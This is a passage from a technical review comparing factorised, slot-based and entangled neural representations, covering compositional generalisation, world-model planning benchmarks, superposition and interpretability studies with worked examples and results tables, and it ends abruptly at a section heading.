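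One very rare scene can decide how a network codes everything else, because the theory assumes that the network must reproduce every scene exactly. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed small errors, the network ignored very rare scenes, so a corner has to occur often enough to affect the code. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) drops another assumption, that the factors reach the network unmixed or mixed only at right angles, and gives an exact condition for separating factors that arrive as any weighted sums. If two factors affect the inputs in similar ways, the penalty on connections favours coding them together, and the network may mix them even when their full range occurs. A camera picture isn't a weighted sum of the balls' positions, so the condition does not yet cover a learner that sees only film.

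### Noise that grows with activity

Another explanation is noise inside the network. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, researchers trained networks with three hidden layers to compute four unrelated functions, each of a different input, while adding random noise to every neuron. When the noise was the same size for every neuron, the connections mixed all four inputs. When the noise grew with a neuron's activity, as it does in real neurons, the network split into four groups, each computing one function.

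The extra error that the noise causes shows why. For one neuron, this error is proportional to the sum of its squared outgoing connections times a power of its activity. If the noise doesn't depend on activity, the activity factor drops out, leaving an ordinary penalty on large connections. This penalty can't favour separate neurons, because rotating the code doesn't change it. In the ball codes, the squared entries add up to 1 + 1 = 2 with one neuron per ball and 0.64 + 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.64 = 2 after the rotation, so training has no reason to undo it.

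When the penalty depends on activity, rotations no longer leave it unchanged, provided the neurons are of the right type. Networks of ReLU neurons, whose output keeps growing with their input, separated the functions. Networks of sigmoid and tanh neurons, whose output levels off, separated them much less, and a linear network did not separate them at all. Saha and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since neurons specialised in their softplus networks, which resemble ReLU ones, but not in their tanh networks. Replacing the noise with a penalty computed directly from connections and activity avoids the loss of accuracy that strong noise causes. Dropout, a common training method that switches off neurons at random, also imposes a penalty that depends on activity, and it produced separate groups.

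The network could compute the right variables itself. In one version of the task, two of the functions took the scaled sum and difference of two inputs instead of the inputs themselves. The trained network formed the sum and difference in its first layer and kept four separate channels from then on. When the functions' outputs were mixed instead, the network kept the channels separate until the last layer and mixed them there.

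Separated networks were also more robust to noise at test time. A network that mixes its inputs may give the right answer only because unwanted influences cancel out, and noise disrupts this cancellation.

The number of training examples that a network needed before its connections split into groups grew exponentially with the number of functions. A learner has to compare examples that are close together in every input to find out that an output doesn't depend on one of them, and such examples become rarer as inputs are added. If "close" means within a quarter of each input's range, there are 4⁴ = 256 neighbourhoods for four inputs and 4⁸ = 65,536 for eight. Each neighbourhood needs at least as many examples as there are inputs, so the total rises from about 1,000 to more than 500,000. If the learner were given the pairing of inputs and outputs in advance, it would need about as many examples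 for eight functions as for one.

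## Generalisation to new combinations, compared with entangled models

Saanum and colleagues found that a model without separate slots for objects predicted moving objects about as well as one with them. If slots have an advantage, it should be clearest in scenes that combine familiar parts in new ways.

### The combinatorial gap

Suppose the film of the two lanes never shows both balls beyond position five at the same time. Each ball still appears at all ten of its positions, but 25 of the 100 pairs of positions are missing. These missing pairs are the film's combinatorial gap, the combinations that don't appear in training although each of their parts does. A third ball or an eleventh position would lie outside the gap, because the film never shows either.

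When a learner acts, the combinations include its actions. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) defines Z1 to ZK as the sets of values that the state's K factors take in the training data, and A as the set of actions. The gap consists of all the combinations in Z1 × … × ZK × A that never occur in training.

Recordings of someone pursuing a goal tend to leave large gaps of this kind. Suppose the operator brakes lane A exactly when ball A is at seven or beyond. A model that ignores the brake and learns that A slows down from position seven onwards will predict this film as well as a correct model. The mistake appears only when someone releases the brake with A at eight. Nam and colleagues prove that if actions make a difference, a model that ignores them must be wrong somewhere in the combinatorial space, because it gives the same prediction for two actions with different effects.

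A factorised model narrows the gap but does not always close it. With a brake on each lane there are 10 × 10 × 2 × 2 = 400 combinations of positions and brakes, but A's own rule has only 20 possible inputs. If training covers all 20, a correct rule for A works in any scene, however unusual the scene is as a whole. Nam and colleagues give a sufficient condition for generalising, which is that the inputs that matter for each factor's next value must fall within what training covered for that factor. With the operator who always brakes from seven onwards, only ten of A's 20 inputs occur. A factorised model then has no data on a ball at eight with the brake off, so its prediction for that case is only a guess.

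### What a fair comparison holds equal

A slot model may outperform an entangled one on new combinations for reasons other than its slots. It may be built on a better pretrained network, have more training data or computing power, or have a representation that is smaller and so easier for the next network to use. A fair comparison has to hold all of these equal.

Kapl and colleagues compare entangled and object-centred representations by using each to answer questions about pictures. They start from DINOv2, a network pretrained on photographs without labels, which turns a picture into 256 vectors of 384 numbers, roughly one for each small patch. These patch features are the entangled representation, since no vector belongs to a particular object. For the object-centred representation, they train Slot Attention to compress the same features into seven vectors, called slots, of 256 numbers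 each. A transformer then receives either representation and a question in English, and picks an answer from a fixed list.

The patch features contain 98,304 numbers, compared with 1,792 for the slots, so the transformer that reads the patches needs about four times as much computation per training step as the one that reads the slots. Kapl and colleagues therefore also compare accuracy at equal amounts of computation. To separate the effect of slots from that of size, they add a version that compresses the patch features into seven vectors with an ordinary trained layer, and another that expands the seven slots into 256 vectors.

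Kapl and colleagues count only the computation used by the transformer that answers the questions. The reduction they find with slots therefore leaves out the computation needed to produce the slots, which includes training the slot encoder for 300,000 steps on pictures from each test world.

### Questions about unfamiliar objects

Kapl and colleagues use three computer-generated worlds. In one of them, CLEVRTex, each object has one of eight shapes, three sizes and eight materials, giving 192 possible objects. They set aside a fifth of these for testing. The easy, medium and hard training sets use 80, 40 and 20 percent of the 192. Each set has 40,000 training pictures of three to six objects, with about 42 questions per picture. A test picture might show a large teapot in blue denim when the training pictures included teapots, large objects and blue denim, but never all three in one object.

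The table gives the percentage of questions about such pictures that the transformers answered correctly with patch features, and how many percentage points higher or lower they scored with slots. The last column is for a transformer that received a list of every object's true properties instead of a picture.

| Training set | Small transformer, patches | Change with slots | Larger transformer, patches | Change with slots | Larger transformer, true properties |
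|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 69.5 | +7.0 | 85.4 | −2.9 | 99.2 |
| Medium | 58.8 | +12.3 | 70.3 | +3.0 | 97.5 |
| Hard | 50.0 | +5.6 | 55.4 | +0.1 | 76.2 |

Slots help the small transformer on every training set. The larger transformer can learn much of what slots provide without them, and on the easy set it does better with patches than with seven slots. With eleven slots, its score on that set rises to 85.7, slightly higher than with patches.

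On the hard set, the larger transformer did badly on new objects with either representation. It correctly answered 92.9 percent of questions about familiar objects with patches and 90.2 percent with slots, but only about 55 percent of questions about new objects with either. A transformer given only the question, without the picture, got about 41 percent. Slots reduced the drop in accuracy from familiar to new objects by less than three percentage points.

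Compactness alone doesn't explain the gains with the small transformer. Compressing the 256 patch features into seven vectors with an ordinary layer made the results 1.2 to 4.8 points worse than using all 256. But compactness seems to matter once the vectors describe objects. When Kapl and colleagues expanded the slots into 256 vectors, the gain fell from 7.0 points to 0.1 on the easy set and from 5.6 to 1.0 on the hard set.

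Slots had much smaller effects in the other two worlds, one containing vehicles and the other household objects. There, they changed results by between −0.3 and +1.6 points for the small transformer and between −3.5 and +0.4 points for the larger one. Slots built on a second pretrained network, SigLIP2, again helped mainly the small transformer. The large gains on CLEVRTex are the best case for slots. Overall, the results show a modest advantage when the network that reads the representation is small.

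### Planning in familiar territory

Researchers usually test a world model's predictions by planning with them. The planner tries sequences of actions in the model, looks for the one whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal, carries out some or all of it, and plans again.

*GOLeWM* (Donninelli and Panizon, 2026) trains a slot encoder together with two predictors. One forecasts each slot, and the other merges the slots into a single vector for the whole scene and forecasts that. An extra loss term keeps the scene vectors spread out so that the encoder can't map every image to the same vector. The model learns from recorded images and actions, without reconstructing the images.

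The paper compares its model with LeWorldModel, an entangled model that encodes each picture as one vector and uses the same spreading term, and with DINO-WM, which predicts DINOv2's patch features. It also tests a variant of its own model whose slots learn by reconstructing pictures. In Two-Room an agent has to pass through a doorway, in Reacher an arm has to match a target pose, and in Cube a robot has to move a cube. Each score is the percentage of goals reached.

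| Model | Two-Room | Reacher | Push-T | Cube | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOLeWM, planning with slots | 99.8 | 83.6 | 96.1 | 92.0 | 92.9 |
| GOLeWM, planning with the scene vector | 89.8 | 83.0 | 88.1 | 71.3 | 83.1 |
| Slots trained by reconstruction | 99.8 | 84.7 | 81.0 | 63.9 | 82.3 |
| LeWorldModel | 84.3 | 82.7 | 84.7 | 67.3 | 79.8 |
| DINO-WM | 100.0 | 79.0 | 74.0 | 86.0 | 84.8 |

Donninelli and Panizon did not run LeWorldModel or DINO-WM themselves, but took the scores from Zhao and colleagues (2026), whose test procedure they followed. The comparison is reliable only if the two procedures match closely, because small differences can change the scores a lot. For example, Nam and colleagues count an attempt at the cube task as successful only if both the gripper and the cube reach their goals, and in their tests LeWorldModel succeeded 30.7 percent of the time instead of 67.3.

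Comparing the first two rows of the table avoids this problem because both use the same trained encoder and planner. Planning with slots raised the average by 9.8 points, mostly through gains on the two tasks that involve moving an object. However, the two predictors also differ in design and depth, so the slots may not account for the whole gain. Having slots isn't enough, since the variant trained by reconstruction, in the third row, did worse on average than DINO-WM, which has none.

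The slots also depend on the entangled half of the model. In single training runs on Push-T, the full model reached 98.3 percent of its goals. This fell to 56.0 percent without the predictor for the scene vector, and to 1.3 percent without the term that spreads the scene vectors out.

Each of these goals is the picture that appeared 25 steps after the starting picture in a training recording, so the planner never has to reach an arrangement that the data lack. GOLeWM is good evidence that slots can help a planner, but it provides no evidence about the combinatorial gap.

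### What GOLeWM's slots contain

Donninelli and Panizon also checked how cleanly the slots divide the scene. On Push-T, they fitted linear readouts of the pusher's position and of the block's position and angle. A score of 1 means that the estimates correlate perfectly with the true values.

| Representation | Pusher's position | Block's position | Block's angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four slots together | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
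| Scene vector | 0.983 | 0.992 | 0.850 |
| Slot focused on the pusher | 0.999 | 0.873 | 0.526 |
| Slot focused on the block | 0.688 | 0.999 | 0.934 |
| Slot focused on the background | 0.676 | 0.884 | 0.397 |

Each object's own slot gives the most accurate estimate of that object, as the design intends, and merging the slots into one vector makes the block's angle harder to estimate. But the pusher's slot also gives a fair estimate of the block's position. This may be partly because the pusher is often near the block in the data, so its position alone is a clue to the block's.

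The background slot's information about the objects is harder to explain away. The slot accounts for less than 0.01 percent of the variation in the four slots, yet a small neural network trained to recover positions from it scored 0.966 for the pusher and 0.986 for the block. The planner measures squared distances between slots, so such tiny variations barely affect its choices, but the slot predictor still receives them. GOLeWM's slots differ more in emphasis than in content, much like the partly mixed slots that Brady and colleagues found in Slot Attention.

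### Planning beyond the recordings

A harder test is to train the model on random movement and then use it to complete a task. In *Slot-MPC*, Spieler, Villar-Corrales and Behnke (2026) trained a slot-based world model on recordings of a simulated robot arm moving at random. A separate network, trained to imitate a small set of expert demonstrations, gave the planner its first guess. The planner then used gradients to adjust that guess and reduce the predicted distance to the goal.

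The system stacked one block on another in 21 of 50 attempts, and a version without slots did so in 10. On a harder assembly task called Square, the counts were 11 and 2. Slots made almost no difference on two easier tasks, pressing a button (32 against 31) and pulling a lever (26 against 24).

DINO-WM failed every attempt at all four tasks, but it had no demonstrations to start from. Slot-MPC without its first guess also failed every attempt at stacking and at Square, so the version without slots is the better comparison. The world model may not be responsible for the difference between the versions with and without slots, because the network that copies the demonstrations also uses the slots. With no planning, that network succeeded 18 times at stacking and 9 times at Square. Planning added only 3 successes at stacking and 2 at Square.

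### Better slots and unfamiliar appearances

Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026), in *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, tested whether separating objects better leads to better plans. They saved a slot encoder at several points during its training and built the same kind of world model on each saved version. On Push-T, planning success correlated strongly with two standard measures of how well the slots match the true objects (0.96 and 0.94). The gains levelled off once the slots were good, and did so early on the cube task.

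The correlation doesn't prove that separation is the cause, because an encoder saved later has also had more training, which may improve its slots in ways these measures miss. GOLeWM also gives some reason for doubt. Removing the training term that keeps each slot on similar content made its slots overlap more, but success on Push-T fell only from 98.3 to 97.0 percent.

Good slots made other aids unnecessary. C-JEPA, which learns by filling in hidden objects, reached 85.3 percent on Push-T with a weak slot encoder and a direct reading of the robot's position. Nazirjonov and colleagues reached 84.7 percent with a better encoder, without hiding objects or using the position reading. Hiding objects without the position reading made planning worse with both encoders. In this task, hiding objects seems to have made up for poor slots more than it taught the model about interactions.

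Nazirjonov and colleagues then tested the models on objects with unfamiliar colours. The slot model kept the highest success rate, while DINO-WM's fell moderately and LeWorldModel's collapsed. The slot model and DINO-WM both use frozen features from networks pretrained on photographs, whereas LeWorldModel learns its visual features from the task recordings alone. The researchers conclude that the pretrained features are probably the main source of robustness, with slots adding less. A new background colour was difficult for all three models, especially LeWorldModel.

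Every model failed when an object's shape changed. A new shape changes how the block responds to a push, so the model needs a different rule of motion as well as a new picture. These tests mostly introduce new values rather than new combinations of old ones, so they fall outside the combinatorial gap, and the argument for factorised models does not imply success on them.

### Correct factors are not enough

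The transformer that received every object's true properties did not have to learn to separate them. It correctly answered almost every question about new objects on the easy set but only 76.2 percent on the hard set, although it still answered 99.6 percent of questions about familiar objects correctly. A network can receive "teapot" and "denim" as separate inputs and still learn a rule that works only for the pairs in its training data.

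In 2021, Milton Montero and colleagues found a similar problem in networks that draw pictures. They trained three families of autoencoders, which compress a picture and redraw it, and left some combinations of properties out of the training pictures. Networks that separated the properties better were no better at redrawing the missing combinations. All of them correctly redrew only the easier ones, as did networks that received the true properties directly.

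In 2025, Qiyao Liang and colleagues studied a simple case in which a network received the coordinates x and y and had to draw a blurred spot at that point. The training data left out part of the picture, and standard networks failed there. Their later layers mixed the two coordinates again, and they drew new positions by overlaying memorised training pictures. The networks succeeded when a change in their design, or a careful choice of training pictures, forced them to turn each coordinate into its own pattern of pixels. This fits the extrapolation theorems for additive decoders, which also depend on restricting how the parts combine.

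AnyGoal, a benchmark by Nam and colleagues, tests the same thing for prediction. It adds eight new tasks to four simulated environments, keeping the physics the same. Statistical checks confirm that each factor and each action stays within the range of the original recordings, while the combinations are rare or absent in them. The models train only on the original tasks. Three of the eight tested models receive the true state, such as the positions of the pusher and the block, instead of pictures. The table gives planning success on the Push-T tasks for two entangled models and the best of these three.

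| Task | LeWorldModel | DINO-WM | Predictor given the true state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, the original task | 84.7 | 74.0 | 92.7 |
| Move to a corner without touching the block | 27.3 | 11.3 | 100.0 |
| Push the block onto the target, turned the opposite way | 46.0 | 40.7 | 70.7 |
| Push the block away from the target | 56.7 | 42.0 | 81.3 |

When the new task needed only free movement, the predictors that received the true state planned as well as before or better. They planned worse whenever the task required contact. Success dropped most, from 71–74 percent to 17–25 percent, when a robot that had learned to insert a peg had to pull it out. Their prediction errors also grew. On the task that turns the block the opposite way, one-step errors were 70 to 476 times those on the original task, although the original errors were tiny, in one case 0.000005.

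The difference between free movement and contact follows from Nam and colleagues' sufficient condition. While the pusher moves freely, its next position depends on its own position and the action, and the recordings contain plenty of examples of both. During a push, the block's next position depends jointly on the block's position and angle, the pusher's position and the action. This rule can't be split into separate parts, so a new combination of these values is a new input to the rule itself, as when both balls reach the door between the lanes. Modelling the objects separately doesn't help in these cases.

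Nam and colleagues did not test any slot models. The five models that work from pictures are all entangled. The three that receive the true state have separate inputs, but any input can influence any prediction. AnyGoal therefore shows that the gap is a serious problem for entangled models, and that giving a model the true state does not remove it when objects touch. It is still unknown whether slots would narrow the gap.

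The Sensorimotor World Model did much better than the other entangled models at avoiding the block, succeeding 85.3 percent of the time, about the same as on the original task. Its training requires that the action can be recovered from two successive representations, which makes it harder for the representations to leave out an action's effects. On this task, at least, that requirement gave the generalisation that dividing a scene into objects is supposed to give. It did not help with the two pushing tasks, where success fell to 32.0 and 50.7 percent.

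### Whether more data closes the gap

In 2025, Florian Redhardt and colleagues trained standard networks, with no slots or modules, on families of tasks built from shared components. They found that more data and larger networks were enough for the networks to handle new combinations. They also proved that a standard network can represent such a family with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of components, so a network without modules need not be inefficiently large. When a network succeeded, a linear readout could recover the components from its activity, so it had evidently found them without being given them. These results hold only if the training data cover the space of combinations well enough.

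In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) examine how much training coverage is enough for networks to generalise to new combinations. They trained networks to name two properties of a single object, such as its colour and shape, and controlled how many values each property had and how many pairs of values appeared in training. They chose the best version of each network by its test score, which overstates how well the networks generalise and so makes their failures more convincing.

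Each property had three values, and the networks saw each value with only two of its three possible partners. They were nearly perfect on familiar pairs and much worse on new ones. Accuracy on digits in unfamiliar colours fell by about 78 percent, while accuracy on other properties in the same tests hardly fell. Training on up to four times as many pictures of the same pairs made little difference, and accuracy on new pairs still fell by 60 to 80 percent.

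More variety did help. Uselis and colleagues describe three stages as the share of possible pairs in training rises:

- Below about 10 percent, the networks rely on accidental features and do no better than chance on new pairs.
- Between about 25 and 75 percent, a linear readout can recover both properties, and accuracy on new pairs reaches 60 to 80 percent.
- Above about 75 percent, the network's representation of an object is close to the sum of one vector for each property, and accuracy on new pairs exceeds 90 percent on most of the datasets.

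A representation that adds up in this way makes new combinations easy. If "red cube" is the vector for red plus the vector for cube, then

blue cube = red cube + blue sphere − red sphere,

and a network that has seen the three objects on the right can recognise the one on the left. Uselis and colleagues prove that, with such a representation, two pairs for each value are enough to classify all the others. With ten colours and ten shapes, that means 20 of the 100 pairs. The sum has the same form as the one that lets an additive decoder draw combinations that were never filmed.

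However, the networks reached this state only after training on most of the pairs it would have let them infer. Three quarters of 100 pairs is a practical amount of data. But if six balls with ten positions each required the same share, a learner would have to see 750,000 of the million possible scenes, whereas a learner with a separate table for each ball only needs to see each ball in each of its ten positions. The experiments cover only two properties of one object, so they don't show whether the required share stays as high with more parts.

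Large pretrained networks generalise better to new combinations, but still imperfectly. Uselis and colleagues tested several, including DINOv2 and CLIP, which is trained on captioned pictures. After training on two pairs for each value, simple classifiers that assumed an additive representation identified some properties of new pairs with more than 90 percent accuracy and others much less accurately. Results improved for every network when the classifiers trained on more pairs. Even LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned pictures, has no examples of most noun-adjective pairs.

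### Which conditions favour which model

Slots work better when computing power is limited. In Kapl and colleagues' easy test with vehicles, a network reading patch features needed 1.5 times as much computation to match the best result with slots, and three times as much to beat it by 3.5 points. In the hard test, it still did worse than slots with three times the computation. The difference is larger in planning, where the model has to run many times for each decision. On the button and lever tasks, Spieler and colleagues' planner takes 0.42 seconds per decision, while DINO-WM takes 144 seconds. Much of this difference arises because Spieler and colleagues' planner follows gradients instead of sampling, but their slot model still needs only 4.2 seconds with a sampling planner.

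Entangled models tend to match or outperform models that represent objects separately when data are plentiful and varied and a capable network reads the representation. With household objects and the larger transformer, patch features outperformed slots only on the full set of 40,000 pictures, and only when those pictures showed enough different objects. Variety mattered more than quantity for both designs. Nearly every model trained on about 16,000 pictures from the easy set did at least as well as the same model trained on 40,000 pictures from the medium set, which contains half as many kinds of object.

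Both factorised and entangled models need pretrained features to handle unfamiliar colours and textures. A correctly factorised rule has a built-in advantage on new arrangements of objects that do not touch, as long as the training data include every state and action of each object. This advantage disappears when objects touch, because the data must then cover the combinations in which they meet.

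## Interpretability, compared with entangled models

Researchers who call factorised models easier to interpret may mean that a person can read a variable from one place in the model, find a computation in one place, or change one part without disturbing the rest. The look-up tables for the two lanes show how a model can have one of these properties without another. Suppose an engineer wants ball A to roll from position three with probability 0.5 instead of 0.8.

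| Task | Separate tables | Joint table |
|---|---|---|
| Read A's position | Look at A's entry | Work it out from the scene number (27 means A is at three) |
| Find A's rule | Ten rows | All 100 rows, mixed with B's rule |
| Make the change | Edit one row | Edit ten rows, keeping B's chances the same in each |

All four probabilities in row 27 of the joint table have to change, from 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04 to 0.40, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.10. This makes the joint table awkward to edit, and it is easy to read only because someone numbered the scenes in order. If the scenes were numbered randomly, a reader would need a key with 100 entries. Neural networks don't have labelled rows, so each of the three claims needs its own experiment.

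### Reading a variable off one place

A linear readout can often recover a variable from an undivided network, but the researcher has to know which variable to look for. People find it harder to work out what a network's numbers mean without being told. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, tested this with models that turn a few numbers into a picture or a curve. Participants saw a target and the model's current output, and moved sliders, one for each of the model's numbers, until the output matched the target.

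With one slider per ball, a person could put ball A in place and then ball B. If the sliders controlled the sum and difference of the positions, two moves would still be enough, but usually neither ball would be in place after the first correct move, so the person couldn't tell that the move was right.

Ross and colleagues used two datasets, one of pictures of simple shapes and one of curves made by adding a line to a wave. Each picture or curve has five underlying properties. They compared an ordinary autoencoder, which mixes the properties, with a variational autoencoder, whose training tends to separate them, and a hand-built model in which each slider controls one property. For each dataset, 15 online participants tried all three models. The table gives the percentage of targets the participants matched.

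| Model | Shapes | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 15 | 34 |
| Variational autoencoder | 51 | 63 |
| One property per slider | 75 | 83 |

These differences are large, but the best model did not have to learn to separate the factors. On handwritten digits, whose true factors are unknown, the best model had learned from digit labels to keep the digit's identity in a separate control. Participants using it matched 73 percent of targets, compared with 38 percent for the ordinary autoencoder.

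The results depended heavily on the test. In another version, participants looked at example outputs and guessed whether one hidden number was low, medium or high. On the curves, they were right 81 percent of the time with the ordinary autoencoder and 65 percent with the hand-built model. Interviews suggested that participants were matching pictures by eye without trying to understand the model.

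*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) notes that switching to a simpler architecture is neither necessary nor sufficient for users to understand a system.

### Locating a computation in one place

A circuit is a part of a network that can perform a task without the rest. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights (the strengths of the connections between neurons) to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 small tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, they looked for the smallest circuit that did the task well.

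These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models that predicted code equally well. The model could still do the task when the researchers froze everything outside a circuit at its average activity, but its performance collapsed when they froze only the circuit.

One circuit also let researchers predict a mistake the model would make. The circuit estimated how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. A longer list should dilute that average, and the model did fail on longer lists, as did dense models of similar ability.

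Gao and colleagues studied three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Making a model of a given size sparser made it worse at predicting code. They have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

Studying every weight avoids choosing convenient examples. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, automated the work as follows:

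1. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most.
2. A language model looked at those places and wrote short rules for when the weight matters.
3. They restored the weight only where a rule applied, which had to undo at least 75 percent of the damage.
4. They restored it only where the rule did not apply, which had to undo at most 25 percent.
5. They repeated the test on ten sets of text that the language model had not seen.

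On new text, 9.6 percent of the sparse model's non-zero weights passed, compared with 1.5 percent for a dense model with the same architecture. On the text used to derive the rules, the figures were 21.4 and 13.2 percent, so many of the dense model's rules did not carry over. The comparison clearly favours sparsity, but about nine in ten of the sparse model's non-zero weights still had no reliable description, and a rule for when a weight matters doesn't explain what the weight does.

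Making a network's connections sparse does not assign its parts to particular objects or tasks, so some researchers train networks directly for modularity. In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) gave each neuron a position in space and penalised long connections, so neurons that work together ended up close to each other. On simple tasks, diagrams of the trained networks showed the structure of the learned formulas.

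Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, instead added a training penalty that discourages clusters of neurons from interacting. In image classifiers, they found that this made circuits smaller but did not make the clusters specialise more in particular tasks. A network trained this way on the two lanes might have a small circuit for A and another for B, both spread over the same clusters.

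The attention between slots is the natural place to enforce sparsity in models of objects. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes SPARTAN, an object-centric world model whose training penalises attention links while requiring its predictions to be as good as a dense counterpart's. On our table, a model like this should keep a link from B to A only when the balls meet at the door. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) applies a similar penalty to already trained models, and recommends checking interpretability separately because having fewer links doesn't establish it.

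### More features than dimensions

Even when the factors in the world are separate, a network may have too few neurons to represent each one separately. Superposition means representing more features in a layer than it has dimensions. Suppose there are three lanes and a layer with only two neurons. The network can give each ball a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two, multiply each direction by its ball's position, and add the results. A ball that has left the table contributes zero.

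If only ball A is on the table, at position six, reading along the three directions gives 6, −3 and −3, and treating negative values as zero recovers the scene exactly. If A and B are both at six, the readings are 3, 3 and −6, so both balls seem to be at three. If all three are at six, their contributions cancel and the table looks empty. The code fails when several balls are present, even though the balls never affect each other, so it is useful only if they are rarely on the table together.

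The overlap in this example is as small as it can be. Under the Welch bound, the squared dot products of unit-length directions in m dimensions average at least 1/m over all ordered pairs, including each direction paired with itself. For three directions in a plane, the nine squares must therefore add up to at least 4.5. The three self-pairs contribute 3, so the other six must average at least 0.25. Directions 120 degrees apart reach this minimum, because each of those six products is −0.5 and its square is 0.25.

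Superposition is a leading explanation of why single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things. The small transformers that kept five factors in nearly separate subspaces had far more dimensions than they needed, so there was little pressure to pack the factors together.

### Changing one part without disturbing the rest

Overlap also makes an edit to one object change the readings for others. In the three-ball code, moving A forward by one position changes the readings for the other two balls by −0.5 each. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, prove a general version for a simplified linear model. The part of their error bound that comes from an edit of size δ is proportional to δ² times the sum of the squared overlaps with the other features, averaged over features. For the three balls, that sum is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Because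 of the δ² factor, moving a ball two positions gives a term four times as large as moving it one. If the features were at right angles, the term would be zero.

Miller and colleagues apply the principle of independent causal mechanisms to a network's internals, where changing one feature should not change the effects of the others. Because the principle is about the world and doesn't imply that a network stores independent things in orthogonal directions, they added a training penalty to encourage orthogonality.

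They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few features from a long list. Theirs had 65,536 features, and 20 could be active at once. They trained it to reproduce the activity of a language model, Gemma 2 2B, with a penalty on the overlap between features. They then fixed the list of features, inserted the autoencoder halfway through the model, and fine-tuned the model around it on mathematics problems. The penalty reduced the overlap without significantly changing the model's accuracy on a standard set of word problems.

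To test edits, they used 12 features that stood for men's first names and 30 word problems about men. Whenever the feature for one name became active, they replaced it with the feature for another, which gave 12 × 11 × 30 = 3,960 cases. The new name appeared in the answer 74.9 percent of the time with the strongest penalty and 62.2 percent without one, and accuracy on the problems was about the same. When they replaced "Mike" with a feature for aquariums in one problem, the model wrote about Aquaman and still got the right answer.

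The evidence that other features were disturbed less is weaker. The score for how much of the original wording survived the edit was 0.773 with the strongest penalty and 0.763 with no penalty, but 0.746 and 0.730 with two milder penalties. The names also don't affect the arithmetic, as the researchers acknowledge. A harder test would be to change the number of letters Mike writes and check that the model changes only the steps that depend on it.

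### Correct outputs from disorderly networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that ordinary training can produce networks with correct outputs but badly organised internals. They call a representation fractured if it handles one concept in several disconnected pieces, and entangled if things that should be independent influence each other. Suppose a network has learned A's rule twice, once for when B is in the first half of its lane and once for when B is in the second. Its predictions can be perfect, but editing one copy will change A's predicted behaviour only when B is in the corresponding half.

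Kumar and colleagues' main example is a network that draws a skull. It takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so each neuron's response to all possible inputs can be drawn as a picture. The network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. They then used ordinary training to get a second network, with the same layers but new starting weights, to draw the same skull.

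The two networks produced skulls that looked the same. In the bred network, symmetric patterns appeared in the early layers, separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth, and changing certain single weights altered the width of the mouth or made the skull wink. In the trained network, the patterns were irregular, the two sides matched only at the output, and changing any single weight distorted the picture. The researchers also tried other combinations of neurons and random changes to many weights at once, in case they had been looking along the wrong directions, and still found disorder.

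This is good evidence that correct outputs don't guarantee an orderly internal structure, but it comes from tiny networks that each draw one picture. The mouth and eyes never vary separately in the training data, so the network can't learn from it that they are separate parts. The networks that did separate balls or hidden factors were trained on data in which those factors varied. People had chosen the bred network's ancestors over many generations, which may have favoured networks whose pictures change in sensible ways.

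For larger models, Kumar and colleagues rely on behaviour. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but got three chickens, two ducks and four geese wrong every time. This could be because it has separate counting procedures for objects and animals, or because it has a single unreliable procedure that the wording can disrupt.

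In a follow-up, *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained networks alongside a second network that tried to compress their internal activity, and penalised activity it could not compress. Networks that drew a butterfly often developed more symmetric patterns, though this depended on the random starting point. One version had many near-duplicate neurons, so its patterns were regular without dividing the butterfly into parts. On modular division, the best version of the method cut the typical training needed to solve unseen problems from 98,000 steps to 8,000. The method sped up learning here, but the experiments did not test whether people understood the networks better.

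A model can also be easy to read and wrong about the world. If one motor shakes two balls, a separate table for each ball is easy to read, but together the tables give the wrong probability that both balls roll. In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) stress that interpretability methods explain the model and not the world. They cite work by Vafa and colleagues, whose models predicted the paths of planets accurately without learning Newton's mechanics. Posner and colleagues conclude that training has to encourage explanatory structure, because later analysis can't extract what the model never learned.

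### Slots that do not match objects

Slots make a scene easy to interpret only if each slot holds one object and nothing else. In *Slot-JEPA* (2026), Wen, Xu and colleagues state that a slot in their model may cover several entities, part of an entity, or background. The model represents a video with a fixed set of slots, which record what things look like, and masks, which record where each slot's content appears in each frame. The predictor forecasts the masks.

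Two identical balls could easily share a slot in such a model because they look the same, and the slot's mask would then cover both. Wen and colleagues summarise each mask by its area and centre when they search past frames for similar situations. The centre of the shared mask is level with position five whether A is at three and B at seven, or A is at four and B at six. The summary therefore keeps the sum of the positions and loses the difference, although the full mask still shows where both balls are.

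More slots allow a finer division but make prediction take more computation. A slot that covers the right object can still contain information about others, as tests of GOLeWM's slots showed, so editing it may change the forecast for both balls.

### What a direct comparison would measure

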